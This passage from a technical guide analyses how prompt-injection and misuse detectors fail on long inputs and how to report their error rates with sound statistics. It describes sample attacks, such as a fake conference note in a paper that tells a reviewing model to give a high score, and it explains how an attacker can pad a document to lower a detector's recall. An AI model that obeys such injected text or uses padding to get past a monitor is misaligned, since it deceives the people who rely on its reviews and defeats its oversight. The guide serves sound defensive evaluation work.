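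MultiMax is a probe with several scoring units, called heads. Each head takes the highest score it gives to any token, and the probe adds up these maxima. A short attack can therefore dominate the result in an input of any length, but so can a few unusual tokens in harmless code. Long inputs are more likely to produce a high score because each head takes its maximum over more tokens, which can number almost a million. The 20-head version missed no long attacks but flagged 82.14% of long benign prompts, compared with 1.12% of short benign ones.

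The rolling attention probe combines the two methods. It computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. A single strange token has less influence than in MultiMax because it is averaged with the other tokens in its window, and the rest of the document can't dilute an attack that fills the window. The linear probe with a moving average is a cruder version of the same idea. At each token, its running score is half the current token's score plus half the previous running score, so a few high-scoring tokens in a row can trigger it. This probe missed few long attacks but flagged 13.55% of long benign prompts.

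Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the best ones, found another design based on maxima. The design scales each value with a learned gate, then takes both the highest and the lowest value over the tokens. The final training used only short inputs, but the search used some long ones to score candidate programs. The design's good result on long inputs is therefore weaker evidence that a design can generalize from short data alone.

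Training the attention probe on long inputs cut the share of long attacks it missed from 87.88% to 1.34%, so the design can handle long text if the training data includes some. But the training cost 22 times as much. The model's activations for inputs of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the accelerators' memory, so the team had to build a system to move data in and out during training. Changing the probe's design brought most of the benefit without that expense.

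The long-attack figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest. All of them except the rate for the probe with long training are multiples of 1/231, which suggests a test set of about 231 long attacks, although the paper lists 1,718. If so, the attention probe missed 203 attacks and the rolling probe missed seven.

The effect of input length also varied among prompted models. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.58% of short attacks and 6.06% of long ones, while the smaller Flash Lite missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones. Each prompted model therefore needs its own test on long inputs, even if a related model has passed one.

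### Prompt injection detectors on long documents

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests prompt injection detectors on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. It has four tasks: reviewing a scientific paper, screening a résumé, summarizing an email thread and reviewing a code change. Each task uses 100 documents generated by GPT-5 as well as real ones, including rejected conference papers and emails from the energy company Enron.

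The attack in the detector tests impersonates an authority. In a paper, for example, the attack is a fake note from the conference organizers instructing the reviewing model to give a score of 8 or 9. The nine detectors include fine-tuned encoders, methods that use a language model's internal signals, and methods that prompt a model. Each cell gives the FPR followed by the share of attacks missed, both in per cent, on the generated documents.

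| Detector | Papers | Résumés | Emails | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 43 / 3 | 35 / 0 | 43 / 21 | 23 / 19 |
| DataSentinel | 100 / 0 | 99 / 0 | 77 / 14 | 54 / 0 |
| Known-answer detection | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| DistilBERT | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Embedding vectors | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
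| PIShield | 0 / 34 | 0 / 45 | 0 / 85 | 0 / 13 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 4 / 62 | 0 / 42 | 1 / 98 | 0 / 37 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 75 / 0 | 41 / 0 | 95 / 0 | 73 / 5 |

Four of the detectors gave the same verdict on every document, with or without an attack. That makes them useless in practice, but it doesn't show why they failed. The ProtectAI model may have missed the injections because they came late in the documents and were truncated, because the surrounding text diluted them, or because its threshold was too high. The DistilBERT model's false alarms may have nothing to do with length. Liu excluded what appears to be the same model from his comparison because it flagged every benign passage of 80 to 220 words from software documentation.

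Prompt Guard 2 has a much higher FPR on papers than on short text. In Liu's test, neither of its two versions flagged more than 0.6% of benign tool outputs. If a paper filled 20 windows and the detector had a 0.6% false-alarm rate on each, the independence formula would give a document FPR of 11%, far below the 75% in the table. Accumulation over windows can explain the difference only if papers also trigger more false alarms per window than tool outputs do. A rate of 6.7% per window would be enough.

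Liu and colleagues conclude that most detectors either flag nearly everything or miss the attacks, but PIShield did better than this suggests. It raised no false alarms on either the generated or the real documents. In the generated documents, it caught 87% of attacks in code, 66% in papers, 55% in résumés and 15% in emails. On the real documents, its recall ranged from 26% to 82%. It might have caught more attacks with a lower threshold.

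They also tried cutting the documents into segments and flagging a document if the detector flagged any segment. For most detectors, larger segments led to more misses and fewer false alarms than smaller ones, as expected if dilution dominates in large segments and accumulation in small ones. No segment size gave any detector a good balance. But smaller segments need a higher threshold to hold the document FPR steady, and the experiment reports only how both error rates changed with segment size, so segmentation might still work with recalibrated thresholds.

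Input length also affected the models that the detectors are meant to protect. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues varied how much of a paper the model received, while keeping the paper, the attack and the model the same. The attack never succeeded against an 8-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, when it received only the abstract, but succeeded 78% of the time when it received the full paper.

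### Ranking loss and score shift

A detector can fail on long inputs because its scores shift or because its ranking gets worse. When scores shift, attacks and benign inputs both score higher or lower as length increases, but attacks still score higher than benign inputs of the same length. A threshold chosen for short inputs then works badly on long ones, and a separate threshold for long inputs fixes this. When the ranking gets worse, the detector is less able to distinguish attacks from benign inputs of the same length, and no threshold fixes this.

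To find out why a detector behaves differently on long inputs, an evaluator can compute ROC-AUC, or recall at 1% FPR with the threshold reset for each length, separately for each input length. If these metrics stay high while the FPR at a fixed threshold changes, the scores have shifted. If they fall, the detector has become worse at ranking attacks above benign inputs.

The clearest example of a shift is DeFuse, a small detector from *Defusing Explosive Prompts* that looks for injections designed to wait for a later trigger. With the threshold fixed at its default of 0.5, its FPR reached 100% on documents of 2,000 words. But its ROC-AUC was at least 0.9978 at every length tested, so its scores still separated injections from clean documents almost perfectly at any given length. By the ROC-AUC bound given earlier, an operator who chooses the threshold for each length is guaranteed a recall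 of at least 78% at 1% FPR.

The 20-head MultiMax probe may have had the same problem. Kramár and colleagues selected probes and thresholds again with less weight on missed attacks, which favours higher thresholds. The share of long benign prompts flagged fell from 82.14% to 23.40%, while the share of long attacks missed rose only from zero to 0.87%.

A probe trained with attention but using maxima at test time changed even more. The share of long benign prompts it flagged fell from 43.97% to 3.82%, while the share of long attacks it missed rose from zero to 2.16%. However, it also missed 24.13% of short attacks, up from 8.35%. A high threshold for long inputs and a low one for short inputs could have avoided most of that increase. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the new weighting may also have selected a different training run.

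The mean-pooled linear probe lost ranking ability on long inputs, at least at low FPRs. It flagged 0.5% of long benign prompts and 0.87% of long attacks, hardly better than random scores. Raising the threshold could not increase either figure, so no threshold with an FPR of 0.5% or less would catch more than 0.87% of long attacks. The attention probe kept more of its ranking ability, since it caught 12% of long attacks with no false alarms. A lower threshold would probably have caught more, but the published results don't show how many.

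In some of the classifiers that Chen and colleagues tested, recall and false alarms both fell as inputs grew longer. Between 256 and 32,768 words, Llama Guard 3's recall dropped from 66.1% to 14.5%, and its FPR from 7.9% to 1.8%. Raising a threshold also lowers both rates, so part of the lost recall may come from a shift in scores that a lower threshold would undo. The error rates in LongPIBench don't show whether such a shift occurred, because each detector has only one operating point per task.

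An operator can build a length-aware threshold by sorting benign documents into bands by length and choosing a threshold within each band. This requires no examples of attacks, but keeping the expected FPR at or below 1% requires at least 99 benign documents per band. Detectors that take the maximum score over windows need especially strict thresholds in the longest bands.

Setting a separate threshold for each length band controls false alarms, but recall can still differ between bands. An attacker who controls the whole document can add harmless text to move it into the band with the lowest recall. In the PromptShield calculation, padding a document from one window to twenty would cut the detector's recall from about 95% to 48%, while the document FPR stayed at 1%.

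## How an overall score hides results on long inputs, and how to break results down by length

A detector's recall often differs between short and long inputs, but most evaluations report one figure for the whole test set. That figure is an average weighted by the test set's mix of lengths:

overall recall = Σ (share of attacks in a length bin) × (recall in that bin)

Suppose a detector catches 96% of short attacks and 20% of long ones. If 95% of the attacks in the test set are short, its overall recall is 0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 20% = 92.2%. If 60% of the attacks in service are long, its recall there is 50.4%. In the example service, with 100 attacks a day, it would miss about 50 a day rather than the eight expected from the test set.

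Even if the detector had missed every long attack in the test, overall recall would still have been 91.2%, so the score would hardly have reflected the failure.

Averaging the bins equally gives 58%, but this also assumes a mix of lengths, with half the attacks long. Some evaluations average equally over their source datasets in the same way. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own detector on 16 public datasets, reports a recall of 95.4% on all samples pooled and 92.7% as an average over datasets, at a threshold that flags about 1% of benign inputs. The gap means recall was lower on some of the smaller datasets.

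The overall FPR is an average of the same kind, weighted by the share of benign inputs in each length bin. An operator can measure those shares from traffic and calculate the expected FPR. The lengths of future attacks are harder to predict, because attackers can pad their documents to the length that the detector handles worst. The lowest recall in any bin, 20% in the example, is therefore a better guide to security than an average over a guessed mix of lengths.

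### A published score that mixes lengths

Kramár and colleagues summarize each of their cyberattack classifiers with a "Test Error", a weighted average of nine error rates. An attention probe that misses 87.88% of long attacks has a lower Test Error (3.53%) than a probe that misses none of them (4.50%). The second probe is a 20-head version of their rolling attention probe that uses single-token maxima at test time, as MultiMax does.

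The paper lists all nine rates, so a reader can recalculate the score. The last two columns of the table compare the weights that reproduce the published scores with those in the paper's formula.

| Error rate | Attention | Rolling attention with maxima | Weight that fits | Weight in formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary traffic flagged | 0.3% | 0.4% | 50 | 50 |
| Long ordinary traffic flagged | 0.0% | 6.53% | 50 | 50 |
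| Short hard benign inputs flagged | 10.07% | 9.40% | 2 | 2 |
| Hard benign conversations flagged | 3.28% | 24.59% | 2 | 2 |
| Short attacks missed | 9.98% | 8.35% | 2 | 5 |
| Long attacks missed | 87.88% | 0.0% | 2 | 5 |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 35.91% | 15.44% | 2 | 5 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.40% | 2.79% | 2 | 5 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 43.39% | 22.74% | 2 | 5 |
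| Average with the weights that fit | 3.52% | 4.50% | | |
| Average with the weights in the formula | 7.28% | 5.12% | | |

Applying the weights in the formula reverses the order of the two probes. The likely explanation is that the team averaged the rates within each group (ordinary traffic, hard benign inputs and attacks) and then applied the weights of 50, 2 and 5 to the three averages. In that case, the weight of 5 is spread over five attack sets and the 50 over only two sets of ordinary traffic, so each attack set has a twenty-fifth of the weight of each ordinary set.

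The paper's appendix on the weights doesn't mention this step. It says the team changed the weight on misses once, from 1 to 5, because the original weight led to extremely high miss rates. The results for the original weight fit the same method of calculation. In those results, the attention probe misses 92.21% of long attacks and Gemini 2.5 Pro misses 13.42%, yet both have a Test Error of 0.94%.

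Flagging one more percentage point of long ordinary traffic raises the published score as much as missing 25 more points of long attacks. False alarms on long traffic account for 2.86 points of the second probe's 4.50% score, while missed long attacks account for only 1.54 points of the attention probe's 3.53%. The second probe would have the better score if the weight on each attack set were above about 2.9 instead of 2.

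The score also gives short and long ordinary traffic equal weight, regardless of their shares in deployment. If long prompts made up 1% of ordinary traffic, the second probe would score about 1.9% and the attention probe about 3.6% with the same group weights.

The choice between these two probes therefore depends on the service. The second would flag about one in 15 harmless prompts that contain whole code repositories, which could be unacceptable in a coding product that blocks flagged prompts. The attention probe would leave such a product almost undefended against long attacks. The rolling attention probe that the team selected is better than either, because it produces few false positives and missed attacks on long inputs and has a lower average error with both sets of weights.

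### When length reveals the label

A pooled score can also be too high when attacks and benign inputs differ in length, because a detector can then separate them by length without recognizing attacks.

Length can help to distinguish attacks from benign inputs when researchers collect the two classes from different places. Some of the 16 datasets that Goehausen and Sousa combined contain only attacks, and others contain only benign inputs. If the attack datasets have longer texts, length helps to identify attacks. Length reveals less when researchers insert injections into harmless text, as Liu did with tool outputs, but each attack is still longer than its clean version. A 50-token injection makes a 100-token output 50% longer but a 10,000-token document only 0.5% longer. Adding harmless text of the same length as the injection to the clean version removes the difference.

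To check whether length alone predicts the label, an evaluator can use each input's length as its score and compute ROC-AUC. A value near 0.5 means longer inputs are generally no more likely to be attacks than shorter ones. A value near 0 is as worrying as one near 1, because a detector can also learn that short inputs are attacks. The check can miss a link between length and label if most attacks are of medium length and benign inputs are either short or long, so an evaluator should also compare the share of attacks in each length bin.

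Goehausen and Sousa check the detector instead of the dataset. They compute the correlation between input length and the detector's score, and treat an absolute value above 0.3 as a warning that the detector may be relying on length. They do this for each source as well as overall, because a positive correlation in one source can cancel a negative one in another.

A detector's scores can correlate strongly with input length even if the detector doesn't use length. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs, and 90% of the attacks but only 10% of the benign inputs are long. If a perfect detector scores every attack 1 and every benign input 0, its scores would have a correlation of 0.8 with whether an input is long. Goehausen and Sousa separately mark sources in which the two classes differ sharply in length. An evaluator could also compute the correlation within attacks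 and within benign inputs, where the perfect detector's scores don't vary.

### How pooling can reverse a ranking

The same test set shows how pooling can favour the worse detector. The first detector scores inputs only by whether they are long or short. The second scores them by their text, and has a 0.80 chance of ranking a random attack above a random benign input, whatever their lengths.

| Detector | ROC-AUC on short inputs | ROC-AUC on long inputs | ROC-AUC on all inputs |
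|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Reads the text | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The first detector's high pooled score comes from pairs in which the attack is long and the benign input is short. These make up 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of all pairs, and the detector ranks all of them correctly. In another 18%, the two inputs are the same length and the detector gives them equal scores, which counts as half correct. It ranks only the remaining 1% wrongly, so its pooled ROC-AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. In a service where attacks and benign inputs had the same distribution of lengths, it would do no better than chance.

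Pooling inputs of different lengths can also make a good detector look bad. If scores rise with length, long benign inputs may outscore short attacks, even if the detector ranks every attack above every benign input of the same length. Pooled ROC-AUC counts each such pair as a mistake, although a separate threshold for each length would avoid these mistakes.

Overall recall can't reverse the order in this way if both detectors run on the same attacks at their chosen thresholds. Each length bin then has the same weight in both averages, so a detector with higher recall in every bin also has higher recall overall. The order can reverse when the figures come from different test sets. The detector from the start of this section catches 96% of short attacks and 20% of long ones, and its overall recall is 92.2%. A rival that catches 98% of short attacks and 30% of long ones is better at both lengths,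 but its published recall would be only 64% if its developer tested it on a set in which half the attacks were long.

### Building a table by length

Length bins should be based on the traffic the detector will read, measured in the detector's own tokens. If long inputs are rare, bins whose limits grow by a constant factor are better than bins with equal numbers of inputs, because the top equal-count bin would mix moderately long inputs with extremely long ones. Putting one boundary at the detector's maximum input length also helps, since its behaviour may change abruptly there.

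Each length bin needs both benign inputs and attacks. An evaluator can draw benign documents from the bin, insert injections into some of them, and assign each document to a bin by its final length. A random sample of traffic may contain too few long documents, so the evaluator can collect more of them, then weight each bin's FPR by the bin's share of real traffic to get the overall FPR.

The table gives invented results for a detector tested on 1,000 benign inputs and 300 attacks in each bin. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which the next section explains.

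| Length (tokens) | Share of benign traffic | FPR at global threshold | Recall at global threshold | Recall at 1% FPR within the bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 512 | 80% | 0.4% (0.2–1.0) | 95% (92–97) | 97% (94–98) |
| 513–4,096 | 15% | 1.2% (0.7–2.1) | 90% (86–93) | 89% (85–92) |
| 4,097–32,768 | 4% | 6.0% (4.7–7.6) | 88% (84–91) | 70% (65–75) |
| Over 32,768 | 1% | 18.0% (15.7–20.5) | 85% (81–89) | 41% (36–47) |

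At the global threshold (the single threshold the operator would deploy), the overall FPR is 0.92%, which appears to meet a 1% limit. But inputs over 4,096 tokens make up only 5% of the traffic and cause 46% of the false alarms. In a service with a million inputs a day, that would be about 4,200 of the 9,200 daily false alarms.

The last column shows recall with the threshold reset in each bin to give the same FPR. At the global threshold, recall falls from 95% to 85% as inputs get longer, but the detector keeps its recall that high on the longest inputs only by flagging 18% of the harmless ones. If the operator raised the threshold for those inputs to hold their FPR to 1%, recall would fall to 41%.

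A report needs results from both the global threshold and the separate thresholds for each length bin, because the former show how the system performs as deployed and the latter show how much an operator could gain or lose by adjusting for length. Goehausen and Sousa make a similar comparison across 16 datasets. They apply one threshold to all of them, then find the threshold that would give each dataset the same target FPR and report how widely these thresholds vary. An evaluator could do the same with length bins.

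Bins without data should appear in the table as empty rows. Goehausen and Sousa list long documents among the areas they don't cover, because the longest texts in their public datasets are typically about 8 kilobytes, or very roughly 1,500 to 2,000 tokens of English. Their overall results therefore don't measure performance at the lengths in the bottom two rows of a table like this one.

### Adding the injection's position

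Recall can also depend on where in the document the injection sits. Kramár and colleagues placed harmful requests in three positions, but their main results combine all three. If the positions were equally common, a probe that missed every request in one position and caught all the others would have the same overall recall as one that missed a third of the requests in each position. An attacker could exploit the first probe much more easily.

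Liu and colleagues tested how an injection's position affected the model under attack, but not how it affected detectors. In code reviews, the attack succeeded 53% of the time when it was in the first line and 87% when it was in the last. If a detector also missed more injections near the end, it would miss more of the attacks that are most likely to succeed.

An evaluator can measure the effect of an injection's position by inserting the same injection at the start, middle and end of the same document, then reporting recall for each combination of length and position. Benign documents don't need to be divided by position because they contain no injection. For a detector with a fixed input limit, the injection's distance from the start in tokens is more informative than a label such as "middle", because a 512-token limit covers the middle of an 800-token document but not the middle of a 10,000-token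 one.

Splitting each length bin by position makes each figure less certain unless the test set grows. Dividing the 300 attacks in each bin among three positions leaves 100 per cell. Liu and colleagues calculate for their own benchmark that a 95% interval based on 100 documents can extend about 9.6 percentage points on either side. Each cell should therefore include its count and interval. Using the same documents and injections in all three positions also makes comparisons between positions more precise.

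### Changing the length of the same document

When results are broken down by length, the documents in the longer bins may also differ from those in the shorter bins in subject, format or source, so a fall in recall may not be due to length. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) addresses this by making a long version of each short test item.

The process started with 900 items from a prompt injection dataset based on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. For each item, a language model found the sentence containing the answer, and a second prompt was used to check that this sentence was enough to answer the question. The model then expanded the text before and after the sentence into passages of 1,500 to 2,000 words each, staying on the same topic and not revealing the answer. The 694 items that passed every step became documents of 3,376 to 4,734 words, averaging 4,032.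 Each long document has the same question, answer and answer sentence as its short version.

Phan and colleagues used these pairs to compare defences for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over five kinds of attack. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answered correctly while under attack.

| Defence | Attack success, short | Attack success, long | Accuracy, short | Accuracy, long |
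|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.49% | 75.53% | 39.43% | 29.91% |
| Reminder to ignore instructions in the data | 43.14% | 81.44% | 55.71% | 20.37% |
| User's request repeated after the data | 29.39% | 25.47% | 68.19% | 69.94% |
| INDIRECT-PIA | 0.00% | 0.00% | 68.99% | 72.05% |
| MINE | 0.55% | 0.43% | 91.93% | 89.25% |

The reminder lost its effect on long documents, but repeating the request worked about equally well at both lengths. The result for the reminder depends on the model. With the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, attack success fell slightly on long documents, from 89.80% to 85.48%.

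INDIRECT-PIA is a trained detector that removes the injections it finds. Phan and colleagues don't report its recall or FPR at either length, but the attack success rates are indirect evidence of its recall. One attack, which leads into its instruction through a natural-looking conversation, succeeded about 98% of the time at both lengths without a defence, and never with INDIRECT-PIA. The detector must therefore have removed or disabled nearly all of these injections in both short and long documents.

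INDIRECT-PIA's effect on harmless text is less clear. Under the same attack, the model answered 4.03% of questions correctly with short documents and 20.03% with long ones, which suggests that INDIRECT-PIA often removed the answer along with the injection. A detector that deleted every document would also have an attack success rate of zero. The paper doesn't report results for INDIRECT-PIA on clean versions of the documents, which are needed to measure its FPR.

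MINE, the paper's own method, keeps the passages most relevant to the question and discards the rest, without trying to detect attacks. Its results are stable across the two lengths, but it kept five passages from each short document and 40 from each long one. The results therefore show that MINE can work at both lengths with suitable settings, but they don't show how one fixed setting would perform.

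People wrote the short paragraphs, but a language model wrote most of the text in the long documents, so a detector might also respond to the difference in style. A third version of each item, in which the same model rewrites the short paragraph without lengthening it, would help separate the effects of style and length.

To test a detector with such pairs, an evaluator would run it on the clean and injected versions at both lengths and record the result for every item. If the detector caught 650 of the 694 attacks in their short versions and 600 in their long versions, it might have missed 50 attacks only in their long versions, or missed 90 only in their long versions and 40 only in their short ones. The paired results show which of these happened, which the two totals can't, and identify the documents to examine for the cause.

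## When a small difference between two detectors is only chance

Two equally good detectors will rarely get the same score on a test, because a test set is a sample of the inputs they could receive. In Liu's comparison on AgentDojo, Wolf Defender had a recall of 73.8% at 1% FPR, and the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 had 69.4%. The gap of 4.4 percentage points amounts to 19 of the 432 injected outputs. A different sample of attacks, or of the benign outputs used to set the two thresholds, could have widened or reversed the gap.

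### The standard error of a recall figure

The standard error measures how far a figure typically lies from its true value because of the luck of the sample. For a proportion p measured on n independent inputs,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For Wolf Defender, the standard error is √(0.738 × 0.262 / 432) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured recall gives a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 78%. If someone repeated the test many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true recall.

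The standard error of a difference between two independent figures is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Prompt Guard 2's standard error is 2.2 points, so the difference has a standard error of 3.1 points and a 95% interval of −1.6 to 10.4 points. The interval includes both zero and a lead of ten points, so the two detectors may be equally good, but the result doesn't show that they are.

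Checking whether the two detectors' separate intervals overlap is too strict a test. With these sample sizes, the intervals overlap until the gap between the detectors reaches about 8.5 points, but the interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap is above 6.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends these formulas for evaluations of language models, where developers usually print the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead could be due to chance. The paper suggests reporting the number of test questions alongside each score, with the score's standard error in parentheses.

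### Small counts and zero false alarms

The formulas rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples are roughly normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that the formulas work with thousands of test items but usually give intervals that are too narrow with fewer than a few hundred. In their simulations with 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every item right or every item wrong, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width.

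Even a thousand benign inputs can be too few to estimate a false-positive rate (FPR) well, because the precision of the estimate depends on how many false alarms occur. A detector with a true FPR of 0.1% has a 37% chance of raising no false alarms on 1,000 benign inputs. The standard formula would then give an FPR of exactly zero with no uncertainty.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927:

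(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The Wilson interval contains every candidate for the true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rather than the measured rate. The interval therefore never shrinks to a point or extends below 0% or above 100%.

Shire and Kim used the Wilson interval to check the labels in their set of hard benign inputs. A second annotator relabelled 200 of them and disagreed with the first on one, a rate of 0.5%. The Wilson interval is 0.1% to 2.8%, whereas the standard formula would give −0.5% to 1.5%. It also helps to check the confidence level of published error bars. *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark, plots 90% Wilson intervals, which use a z of 1.645 and are roughly a sixth narrower than 95% intervals.

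If a detector produces no false alarms on n independent benign inputs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its FPR is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because a detector with a true FPR of F has a (1 − F)^n chance of producing no false alarms, and this chance falls to 5% when F is about 3/n.

At their default thresholds, Horizon-Labs and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of Liu's 339 outputs from attack-free tasks. By the rule of three, their true FPR could be as high as 3/339, or about 0.9%. In the example service with a million inputs a day, that would mean almost 9,000 false alarms a day. The larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged two of the 339, with a Wilson interval of 0.2% to 2.1%, so the test doesn't show that it raises more false alarms than the other two.

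The bound is looser for whole tasks. The 339 outputs came from 97 tasks, none of which was blocked, and that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

### Why recall at a low false-positive rate is noisier than it looks

The interval for Wolf Defender and Prompt Guard 2 takes account of the 432 attacks but treats the thresholds as known. An evaluator estimates each threshold from the few highest benign scores, and a different sample of benign inputs would have moved it. A rough formula for m attacks and n benign inputs adds the two sources of error:

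variance of recall ≈ R(1 − R) / m + s² × F(1 − F) / n

The slope s is how many points recall rises for each extra point of FPR near the threshold. Where the ROC curve is steep, a small error in the FPR causes a large error in recall.

The largest PromptShield model's recall rose from 87.8% at 0.5% FPR to 94.8% at 1%, a slope of 14 points of recall per point of FPR. On a test with 432 attacks and 585 benign inputs, the attacks would contribute a standard error of 1.1 points to the recall at 1% FPR. The FPR itself would have a standard error of 0.41 points, which multiplied by 14 gives 5.8 points of recall. Making the recall estimate much more precise would therefore require more benign inputs, since more attacks would hardly help.

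Liu estimated the combined uncertainty for four detectors with a bootstrap. This method draws a new test set of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some inputs appear several times and others not at all, and then recalculates the metric. Liu repeated this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

| Judge | Recall at 1% FPR | Interval from the attacks alone | Bootstrap interval |
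|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4% | 52.7–62.1% | 52.5–62.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 50.6–60.0% | 26.6–75.2% |

The two judges have almost the same recall on the same data, but the Llama judge's bootstrap interval is nearly five times as wide. Liu attributes the width to a few benign outputs with high scores, which make the 1% threshold unstable. The threshold lands above or below a large group of attacks depending on how often those outputs appear in a resample.

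The Llama judge's recall is uncertain because we don't know exactly which threshold gives a 1% FPR, not because the judge is erratic. At any fixed threshold, the 432 attacks would give an estimate of its recall about as precise as Qwen's. Without a larger set of benign outputs to reduce the uncertainty about the threshold, we can't tell which judge is better at a 1% FPR.

Even the wide interval is probably too narrow, because the 585 benign outputs seem to be 195 distinct ones counted three times. Liu replayed the same 339 tool calls under each of three attack templates and labelled an output benign if the attack hadn't changed it. That makes 1,017 outputs, which matches the 585 benign ones plus the 432 others. A second test set with five templates has 975 benign outputs, which is five times 195, and each of the four detectors has the same default FPR on both sets.

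If so, the sixth-highest benign score, which determines the threshold, is the second-highest of 195. The bootstrap treated the copies as separate outputs, so the highest-scoring output was missing from only about 5% of the resamples. It would have been missing from 37% if each output had appeared once in the original set.

The same problem affects the comparison of Wolf Defender and Prompt Guard 2. With 195 benign outputs, accounting for errors in the two thresholds widens the 95% interval for the difference in recall from [−1.6, 10.4] points to about [−7, 16]. This assumes that the errors are independent and that both detectors' recall rises by five points for each extra point of FPR near the threshold.

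Even when every input is distinct, a bootstrap is limited in this part of the curve because it can't produce a benign score higher than those already in the test set. It therefore can't account for a rare benign input that would score higher. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for simple proportions were also too narrow on small samples.

### Comparing detectors on the same inputs

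The interval of −1.6 to 10.4 points is calculated as if the two recalls came from separate sets of attacks, but both detectors read the same 432 outputs. If they tend to catch and miss the same attacks, much of the sampling error affects both recalls equally and cancels out of the difference.

McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the attacks that one detector catches and the other misses. Liu's paper doesn't list these attacks, so the counts in the table below are invented, but their totals match the published recalls, which correspond to 319 and 300 attacks caught.

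| | Prompt Guard 2 catches | Prompt Guard 2 misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf Defender catches | 279 | 40 |
| Wolf Defender misses | 21 | 92 |

The 279 attacks that both detectors catch and the 92 that both miss don't help decide which is better. Only one detector catches each of the other 61 attacks, and if the detectors were equally good, it would be equally likely to be either one. A split at least as uneven as the observed 40 to 21 would then occur by chance about 2% of the time. The paired 95% interval for the difference is 0.9 to 7.9 points, which excludes zero.

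With the same recalls, the detectors could instead disagree on 141 attacks, with 80 caught only by Wolf Defender and 61 only by Prompt Guard 2. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 13% of the time, and the interval is −1.0 to 9.8 points. For chance to be an unlikely explanation, the lead in attacks caught must generally exceed about twice the square root of the number of disagreements. A lead of 19 meets this threshold if there are fewer than about 94 disagreements.

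A test also needs more attacks when the detectors disagree more often. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4.4 points at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 565 attacks if the detectors disagree on 14% of them, as in the table, and about 1,320 if they disagree on a third. Miller gives the general formula, with an example in which detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 questions.

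McNemar's test compares decisions at fixed thresholds. To include the uncertainty in the thresholds, an evaluator can use a paired bootstrap.

1. Draw benign inputs and attacks from the test set with replacement, keeping both detectors' scores for each input drawn.
2. Reset each detector's threshold to the target FPR on the benign inputs drawn.
3. Calculate both recalls and subtract one from the other.
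4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

The same procedure works for PR-AUC and partial ROC-AUC if the evaluator recalculates the area in each resample. For ROC-AUC, the evaluator can also calculate the variance of the difference between two detectors directly, using a formula that DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published in 1988. Each attack's value is the share of benign inputs that it outscores, and each benign input's value is the share of attacks that outscore it. The evaluator subtracts one detector's value from the other's for each input. The variance of the difference in ROC-AUC is the variance of these subtracted values among the attacks divided by the number of attacks, plus their variance among the benign inputs divided by the number of benign inputs.

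A judge that reasons before answering adds another source of noise, because it can give the same text a different score each time. Miller recommends running the model several times on each question, averaging the results, and treating each question as one observation. For a detector, the evaluator should average the decisions, not the scores. A system that averages several scores before applying a threshold is a different detector from one that scores each input once, and may well have higher recall.

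### Attacks made from one template

All of these formulas assume independent inputs. Many test sets contain hundreds of attacks built from a few templates, and a detector that recognizes a template's wording will tend to catch nearly all the attacks built from it. Such a test set provides much less information than the same number of independent attacks would.

Miller describes the same problem in reading tests with several questions about each passage. He corrects for it with a clustered standard error, which adds a term for how strongly the results within a group move together. For equal groups of m items with correlation ρ between items in the same group, the correction amounts to

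clustered standard error = ordinary standard error × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger than the ordinary one.

Liu's 432 attacks consist of 144 from each of three templates. With groups that large, a correlation of 0.05 between results from the same template multiplies the standard error by 2.9, so the 432 attacks provide as much information as 53 independent ones.

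To estimate how a detector would perform on new templates, a bootstrap must therefore resample whole templates, with all their attacks, rather than individual attacks. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the attacks from one template, 80% from another and 46% from a third, an average of about 74%. Resampling individual attacks would give a standard error of about two points, but the spread between the templates implies one of about 14.5 points, because three templates are a tiny sample of the ways to phrase an attack.

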